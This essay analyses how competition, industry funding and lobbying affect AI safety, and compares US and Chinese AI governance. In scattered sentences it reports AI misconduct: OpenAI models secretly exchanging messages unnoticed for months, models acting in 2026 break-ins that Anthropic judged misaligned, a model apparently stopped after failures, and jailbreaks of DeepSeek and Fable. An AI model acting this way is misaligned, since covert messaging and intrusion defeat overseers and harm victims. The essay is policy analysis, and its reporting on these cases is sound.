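Economists have spent decades studying how competition affects safety in industries with far more firms and accidents than AI development. Some studies find that competition reduces safety, while others find that it improves it.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried hospital competition twice. The first time, in the 1990s, health authorities and family doctors bought care from hospitals, which could compete on price, but nobody published each hospital's death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, compared hospitals that had many rivals nearby with hospitals that had few, as the policy began and ended. Where competition was stronger, waiting times fell but more heart attack patients died. Hospitals there had apparently cut waiting times, which buyers could see, by taking effort away from care whose results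 buyers couldn't see.

In 2006 the NHS let patients choose where to go for planned treatment and fixed the price, so hospitals had to compete on quality. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons, Jones and McGuire, 2011) and *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared areas with more and less competition before and after the change. Both found that deaths from heart attacks fell more where hospitals had more rivals. Critics replied that people having a heart attack don't shop around for a hospital. Both papers used those deaths as a sign of how well a hospital was run overall, which is reasonable but leaves some doubt about the cause.

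Competition can make businesses less careful when their customers gain from carelessness. In car emissions testing, a lenient garage helps the driver, but the neighbours breathe the fumes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

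The evidence on banks is more divided. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) found that American banks with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default. A bank with a valuable business has more to lose from failure. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) used differences in when American states admitted one another's banks, and found that banks took more risk when they faced more competition. But Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that loan losses fell after states let banks open branches freely, partly because better-run banks could take business from worse ones.

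An airline's safety seems to depend on its finances as well as its competition. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits tended to precede more accidents, especially at the smaller ones. Yet accident rates across the industry kept falling after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its safety rules, so airlines could compete on price but could not decide for themselves how often to inspect engines.

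How far these findings apply to AI depends on who is harmed and whether customers can detect the harm. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer notices and may switch to another developer, much as patients could choose a better hospital after 2006. Competition should help in such cases, and it may have helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that helps a stranger make a weapon is more like the car that fails its emissions test, because the paying customer may prefer the more permissive product. The NHS of the 1990s is the best comparison for dangers that buyers can't measure. Ratings such as the AI Safety Index could make some of those dangers visible, but only if they measure how models behave as well as what companies publish.

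Keeley's argument about banks suggests that a company worth more than a trillion dollars has reason to be careful, because it has a great deal to lose from a scandal. But as Askell and colleagues pointed out, the worst disasters would cost more than any company has to lose, so the fear of loss may not make a developer careful enough. Rose's work on airlines suggests a further risk if AI investment falls. A developer with huge fixed payments to its suppliers would look for things to cut, and safety could be one of them.

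None of these industries closely resembles AI development. Hospitals treat heart attacks every day, so researchers can count the deaths, but AI has only a handful of leading developers and has so far had no catastrophe. Banks, airlines and garages also worked under licensing rules, which mostly don't exist for AI developers.

### The same developer with and without rivals

OpenAI's own history is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on whether competition makes it less careful. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when no other company had a comparable model on sale, and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, when several developers had models about as good as OpenAI's, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers days for work that had taken months with GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates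 risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports, published shortly before OpenAI added its clause about competitors, that safety reviews had become much shorter.

That is what a race to the bottom would look like, but other things changed over the same period. OpenAI had automated many of its tests, so a day of testing covered more than before. It was releasing models more often, and a small improvement on a familiar model needs less study than GPT-4 did. The company also already had some worries about rivals in 2022, which probably helped to hurry ChatGPT out while GPT-4 was still in testing.

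The evidence that competition makes developers less careful is stronger for their promises than for their conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic both say in writing that what they will commit to depends on their competitors. But both have since held back a model for weeks or months when they saw a problem or wanted more time. Nobody knows whether either would accept a delay of a year, which Anthropic's old policy might have required.

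Companies' internal records could reduce the uncertainty by showing, for each model, when training ended, when testers got access, and how much time they requested and received. If testing time shrank whenever a rival had just launched a model and grew when the company had a comfortable lead, competition would be the most likely cause, provided the models were about equally novel and the tests equally automated. The comparison would need dozens of releases from several developers, and it would measure only the time they spent on testing, which doesn't reliably indicate how many dangers they missed.

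## Whether company money shapes research and regulation

Most of the people best placed to find out whether competition makes AI developers careless work for those developers or depend on them for money, computers or data. Developers also advise the politicians who write the rules for AI. A company can change what a field knows without asking researchers to change their results, so its influence needn't involve dishonesty.

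### How a funder can steer a field

Suppose 100 researchers study how chatbots affect teenagers. Half study teenagers' habits, and half study product features that keep teenagers talking. Each writes one paper a year. If a company then gives the first half enough money and data to write two each, there will be 100 papers a year on habits and 50 on product features. A minister who reads them will probably conclude that habits matter more, even though every paper may be sound. American tobacco companies did something similar for decades by paying for respectable research into causes of disease other than smoking.

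AI developers also control access to their models. Only a developer's staff and the outsiders it invites can look inside a closed model to find out why it misled a tester. Other researchers have to use the same service as customers, on terms the developer can change, or settle for studying an open-weight model. Large experiments also need more computing time than most university grants can pay for.

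Salaries have a slower effect. Companies can pay several times what a professor earns, so they draw away people who would otherwise train students or check the companies' claims. A doctoral student who hopes to work at OpenAI also has a reason not to make enemies there.

Finally, a company can decide what its own staff publish. Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and made researchers get several approvals before publishing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Researchers said the laboratory held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Holding back unflattering results does more damage than an embargo,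 which only delays what outsiders learn, because the published papers then give a false picture.

OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its economic research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 after writing to colleagues that his team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm". Four anonymous sources told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. It also brings in university economists part-time to lead their own projects. Nobody has published a list of the papers that OpenAI supposedly blocked.

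### Industry's growing share of research

Amy Webb complained in 2019 that AI researchers had to go to companies for money. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's advantage in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, which appeared in the journal Science in 2023. A version for policymakers, Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, gives these figures:

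| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks, out of 20, on which industry had the best model, alone or with a university | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

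By comparison, life sciences companies hired 30% to 40% of new PhDs. AI companies were also hiring eight times as many computer science professors as in 2006. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as universities'. Canada's national computing service for academics could meet only a fifth of the demand for graphics processors.

Industry's lead in building models was almost complete before ChatGPT appeared, and it has lasted. Companies working without academic partners made about 92% of the notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025. Universities have kept a much larger role in writing papers than in building models. They can still invent methods and find faults, but they usually have to do so using a model someone else built.

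The MIT project behind the Science study takes money from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture, but its researchers concluded that industry had too much influence. Company funding therefore doesn't decide every result, and any effect would have to show up in averages over many papers.

### Whether funded work is different

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch and Ruas used acknowledgements to identify who funded about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, since authors don't always name their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than other work.

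Citations show whose work other researchers notice, not whether company-funded papers reach conclusions friendlier to the companies. Companies may also simply be good at picking strong researchers. Bias would matter most in papers on AI's ethical and social effects. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study of such papers in top journals, which found that 59% had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company.

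In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 social media papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and their sister journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, written papers with their staff, or taken their money. About 49% of the papers had such a tie, but only 20% contained any sign of it. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration.

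Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers into five groups by the literature they cited. Three groups had about the expected share of industry ties. Ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation, much of which tests how users respond to false headlines, and unusually rare in work on how platforms themselves behave. A company that preferred people to blame users rather than its product would want this pattern. The pattern could also have arisen because the public was demanding research on misinformation and the companies paid for some of it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they haven't proved the money led anyone to change topics.

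Other studies suggest that company involvement narrows AI research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) summarises work by Klinger, Frank and others, who found that AI research was concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies took part. A narrower field can progress faster on what it does study, but people who needed one of the abandoned approaches, such as a method that works with little data, are worse off.

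### The safety questions companies study

What company laboratories choose to study matters more in safety research, because they have the models and the records of what happens when people use those models. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses. A paper with half its authors at a company counted as half a company paper.

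Only 4% of the company papers dealt with any of the high-risk areas, compared with 6% of the university papers. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect by companies, but on these figures universities neglected the same areas almost as much. The breakdown by topic below is more revealing. Its percentages are Strauss and colleagues' counts divided by each group's total output.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
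|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Companies were twice as likely as universities to study accuracy, which paying customers notice, and about a third as likely to study misinformation, which mostly harms other people. We would expect this pattern if commercial interest guided the choice of problems. But the counts are small and the search was crude. It would have missed a medical paper that mentioned patients but never a hospital, a clinician or health insurance.

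Neither group had published anything in the sample on chatbot addiction or on users who form relationships with chatbots. Companies had largely left research on bias to universities and concentrated on testing models and training them to behave as intended before release.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) looked for gaps in that work by sorting 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They identified three neglected areas that the companies had little incentive to take up: dangers that arise when several AI systems interact, systems designed to be safe from the start, and models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them. The first gap now looks serious, because OpenAI failed for months in 2026 to notice that its models were exchanging messages.

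The companies have a good reply to much of this criticism. About 16% of their generative AI papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% at the universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for this work than any of the six universities, by Strauss and colleagues' own count. No university could have paid for the models that some of these experiments required, and other researchers can use the results for free. Companies also publish some findings that embarrass them, such as Anthropic's judgement that its models' behaviour in the 2026 break-ins was misaligned.

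Company money has almost certainly increased the total amount of safety research, but companies may not fund the right mix of it. Work on making a model follow instructions reduces danger and improves the product, so a company has two reasons to fund it. A study showing that a popular feature makes lonely people lonelier would give the company's critics evidence and might drive customers away. Someone with no product to sell has to pay for that study, and the company has to let the researchers see its data.

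### Advice and capture

Legislators need companies' advice too, because few outsiders know how long a safety test takes or what a filter can catch. Regulatory capture occurs when companies use this advisory role, or their money, to shape the rules that should restrain them to suit themselves. Showing that it has happened requires evidence that the companies' efforts changed a rule in their favour and that the change harmed the public. Evidence of harm is necessary because companies often want changes that are also good for everyone else.

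Honest advice holds up when people with nothing to gain check it. If a developer tells a committee that a biology test needs eight weeks, for example, a government laboratory can run the test to see whether it does. Other signs of honesty are that a company says the same thing in public as in private, and that it supports a rule that would cost it money. Support for a costly safety rule is a less reliable sign than it looks, because the rule may also protect established companies from newcomers, as critics charge.

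The changes to a 2025 Texas AI law could reflect either regulatory capture or good advice. Its sponsors first promoted it as the most comprehensive AI law in the country, but the final version dropped most of the duties on private companies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Capture would be a reasonable explanation if only AI companies had asked for those cuts and independent lawyers thought the duties workable. If hospitals and small businesses had made the same objections, legislators may simply have repaired a bad bill. Drafts, written submissions and meeting records would help show which happened.

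Industry's share of witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025. The share from universities fell from 26% to 15%, and the share from government fell from 35% to 10%. The number of people testifying grew from five in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Stanford HAI's chart puts "other", which includes non-profits and civil society, at 38%, although Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group.

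These figures could understate companies' presence, because a think tank funded by technology companies, such as ITIF, would presumably count as "other". They also don't show what the witnesses asked for. Some growth in industry's share was reasonable once companies were building nearly all the leading models. The loss of academic witnesses is more worrying, because they can tell a committee when a company's technical claim is wrong.

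### Lobbying and campaign money

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

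These sums are tiny for these companies. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That would cover a little over an hour's rent on its SpaceX data centres at the top rate in its contract. A university department or a patients' group can't afford as many meetings, even if its advice is better. But companies don't all lobby for the same thing. Anthropic lobbied on subjects including safety standards and export controls, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

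AI companies and their backers put much more money into the midterm elections of November 2026, giving over $180 million to political groups beforehand, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The two main networks wanted different policies. OpenAI's president and some of its investors financed Leading the Future. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which says it supports tighter regulation. Anthropic gave millions to a connected non-profit on the condition that none of it was spent on elections. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. Of that, they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex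 Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law.

The donors probably got less for their money than they hoped. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans the networks backed lost. Anger about data centres helped Democrats win, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

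But election results can miss part of the influence. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, whose methods the AI groups copied, get much of their power from legislators' fear of them. If a candidate stays silent about AI to avoid $10 million of hostile advertising, the results won't show it. The defeats of 2026 should weaken that fear. Rivalry between the two AI networks also makes it harder for any one company to get its way, but AI executives still help decide which candidates voters hear about.

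Campaign Legal Center, which wants limits on political spending, says that the industry's gifts to President Trump's inauguration brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. The timing supports this only in part. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025, but his party had promised to do so in July 2024, before anyone gave to the inauguration. His December 2025 order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws came after the gifts, so they could have contributed to it. But in July 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a bill, although several of the largest technology companies had lobbied for the ban, and states passed 150 AI-related bills that year. Companies plainly have influence in Washington, but they have not fully captured the government.

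### Public money and public computers

More public research could reduce universities' dependence on companies and give legislators independent advice. According to Stanford HAI, the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts, grants and similar agreements from 2013 to 2024, including about $5.9 billion in 2024. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, nearly 50 times the government's 2024 spending. The gap in research funding is probably smaller, because much of the private money pays for data centres and sales staff.

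The median federal AI grant was $304,000, enough to rent 17 Nvidia H100 processors for a year at $2 an hour each. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

One remedy is a shared public computing service. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computers, data and other tools. Brookings thought this was modest compared with what companies were spending. Even if the whole sum were spent on renting chips, it would pay for only about 25,000 H100s at a time, or roughly 1.4% of what OpenAI was using.

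At the same price, the proposed annual budget could still pay for three training runs, each larger than those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models, if nobody used the machines for anything else. Academics would do better to share the machines among hundreds of smaller projects, such as testing open-weight models for hidden loyalties or repeating companies' safety experiments. They would need to keep control of the service, because relying on processors donated by Nvidia or Microsoft would bring back some of the dependence it was supposed to end.

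Public funders steer research as well. The Defense Department accounted for 73% of American public spending on AI contracts and similar agreements from 2013 to 2024. Grants were worth about three times as much in total and came mostly from the National Science Foundation and the health department. A university with several funders, public and private, is better off than one that depends on a single source.

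Computers would also not give researchers access to companies' records. A psychologist who wants to know whether a chatbot worsens depression needs to see how people use it over several months, and only the developer has the logs. Strauss and colleagues propose different levels of access, with limited samples for approved academics, more for accredited auditors, and a legal right for regulators to demand whatever they need. Companies would have to remove personal details first, and would get some protection from lawsuits in return. Academics would also need the right to publish without the company's approval, or the company could still block results it disliked.

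## Whether American and Chinese developers pursue different ends

Amy Webb argues that American AI companies serve their shareholders, while Chinese ones serve the Communist Party. If she is right, Beijing should be directing its developers much more closely than Washington directs its own, and the two countries' models should behave differently in tests.

### The limits Beijing sets

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, before offering the mainland public a chatbot or other generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce anything that undermines state power or national unity. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

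A technical standard sets a test for these duties. The developer writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid China altogether. The rules don't apply to research or to services offered only abroad.

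Officials also steer developers through guidance funds, which put public money, usually alongside private money, into industries the government wants to grow. A national AI fund with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) started in January 2025, and Z.ai took money from several local state funds that spring.

A Chinese firm with three or more Communist Party members has to accommodate a party branch, and state investors hold 1% of important subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, with the right to name a director. Informal pressure probably matters more. In 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech, and ten days later they halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group.

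All this gives Beijing a strong veto over what companies do, but a veto is a poor way to direct what they invent. Within the state's limits, Chinese developers compete for customers much as American ones do. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, a good part of it from Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters and a low priority for the state. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spent heavily on giveaways over the Lunar New Year of 2026 to win users for their chatbots. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models for free but withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

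When the Chinese state's wishes conflict with a company's profits, officials usually prevail. Several companies wanted to buy Nvidia's H20 chip, but in August 2025 officials urged companies not to, partly to make them use Chinese chips. So Webb is right that the state has final authority over Chinese companies, but she overstates how much of their daily work the state decides.

### What the Chinese government says it wants

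At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping described China's aims for AI. He compared AI to a legendary horse that covers a thousand li a day and said it should run both fast and steadily, according to *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua (新华社). He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. At home, a government plan from August 2025 aims for more than 70% take-up of AI devices and agents by 2027.

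Cheap open-weight models suit both aims, because factories and poorer countries can afford them. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), by the Chinese commentator Zhou Li, presents low prices and open weights as China's path, in contrast to the closed models of some American companies. Openness also brings influence, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. But Chinese companies began releasing weights for commercial reasons, so the policy partly follows what they were already doing.

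In November 2026, the party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a much darker assessment, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that an AI rapidly improving itself in an "intelligence explosion" might develop goals that people didn't intend and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

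The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay that doesn't call for slowing AI development. The essay calls on governments to keep AI under human control and set firm red lines, while leaving industry reasonable room to experiment. It says unnamed countries have destroyed trust through unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs. Its plan for rebuilding trust starts with uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief, which would leave the danger it warns about until later. Some readers think the essay gives only the journal's own view, but a party journal seldom prints such a warning if the leadership finds it unacceptable, and the government's AI safety framework had also listed loss of control as a risk in September.

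### How far Washington directs American developers

The United States has no register of chatbots, but the government can influence developers as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are free of what he considers ideological bias. The order is a kind of content rule, but only for models the government buys. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which can cost a company business with both the department and military contractors.

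The government went further on June 12th, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. The Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were and including its own employees, from using that model or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone "to ensure compliance", according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Presumably it did so because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

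Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that officials feared intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could get the models and that people could use them for cyberattacks. Someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* reports that a source told Axios the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved it.

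Anthropic later said that the report that alarmed the government came from researchers at Amazon (statement summarised in MLex, 2026, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Amazon is Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and competitor, so its warning could have been meant to serve the public, Amazon's own interests, or both. In late June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). It then withdrew the order, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

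Washington therefore also has a veto, which it used against a leading American developer without publishing the order or its evidence. The main difference is that the company could object publicly. Anthropic published its objections the same evening, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, and that this was not one. It listed on the stock market five months later. Ma's experience suggests that a Chinese founder would hesitate to object so openly.

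### Comparing the models

Chinese and American models differ most clearly on political questions. In a study published in early 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from both countries. DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of them and Baidu's about 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. Differences in training data explain wrong answers better than they explain refusals, though they could account for some of the gap, since Chinese censors had already removed a lot of material from the web.

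Anyone who downloads the weights can remove much of this behaviour, but people who use the developer's own app can't. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors, and reported almost no loss of reasoning ability. So a foreign business that hosts a Chinese model can change how it answers political questions, though the business has to know which answers to check.

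The best-known comparison on misuse comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result, and the models are now old. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with Chinese rules, under which models are tested most rigorously for forbidden speech.

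The two countries' developers also publish different things. Chinese developers release more model weights and often describe their training methods in detail. DeepSeek put R1 through peer review at *Nature*. The leading American developers hide their methods but publish long reports on whether their models could help with weapons or hacking. Most Chinese developers don't publish such reports. The heads of American laboratories also write essays about losing control of AI, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, found no equivalent from their Chinese counterparts.

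Still, developers in both countries increasingly want to build AI that can improve itself, the aim that matters most to people who fear an AI race. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs, who thinks Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence.

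### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and has restricted the machines that make them. The main test multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers, so it scores

312 × 16 = 4,992

which is just above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a speed of 148, and so a score of 2,368. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, which matters more than raw speed when a company is running a finished model for customers. The rule thus held back training much more than it held back use.

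Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again. In December, Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, which scores more than three times the export limit, if the US government received 25% of the sales revenue. The licensed chips still weren't reaching China in September 2026, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

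Chinese companies could also use chips they couldn't buy by renting computing power abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this, effective immediately, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia and several other countries must now identify who is using the chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences, because the department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

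The controls have held back Chinese computing power more than Chinese models. By Epoch AI's estimate, the five American hyperscalers own about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies together, yet the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. Nobody knows how far behind it would be without the controls, if at all. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money, which is good evidence that the controls hurt. They may do more harm to a Chinese developer that has to serve millions of customers or run thousands of experiments than to one that trains a single model.

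They also increase the differences between the two countries' developers. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, as the Chinese government already wanted.

### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training their own models on American models' answers. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), they had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since 2024. The agencies said the companies sent requests by several routes to get unauthorised access and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of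 'malicious' AI distillation*).

China's Commerce Ministry answered that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that Washington was applying a double standard. It promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li also complain that the agencies gave no evidence.

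Chinese researchers have described the practice in their own papers, so plenty of evidence is public. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a report carried by AsiaOne. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but contain no instruction to use American models.

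The dispute is over how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Ten billion tokens would cost about $250,000 at $25 per million, a typical price for a top model's output, and would be less than a thousandth of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2 in 2025. But worked solutions are far more useful for training than the same amount of web text, so the dispute can't be settled by counting tokens.

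It is also unclear whether using a company's model output to build a competing model is legally theft. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this use, so a company that does it without permission breaks a contract. But American copyright law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote on its own. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting on real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific.

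Copying goes in the other direction too. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to these models. The two groups of developers learn from each other's models and sell to many of the same customers, so the picture of two separate tracks doesn't fit them very well.

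### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI three times in 2026, and much of what they reportedly agreed exists only in what American officials said afterwards.

| Meeting | What a government announced or published | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing signed | The leaders discussed guardrails for AI |
| Washington, September | The White House announced a channel for AI safety and said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" | Xi urged that AI stay under human control, and Trump resisted curbs |
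| Shenzhen, November | A short Chinese record of the meeting with little detail on AI | Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said humans would always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The safety channel is the most practical result so far. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both leaders accepted it. The channel doesn't limit what either side builds, but if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, officials could use it to explain that the break-in was an accident.

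After the November meeting, Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer who spends ten seconds approving a target an AI has chosen is "involved", so the word could permit almost anything. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

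### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

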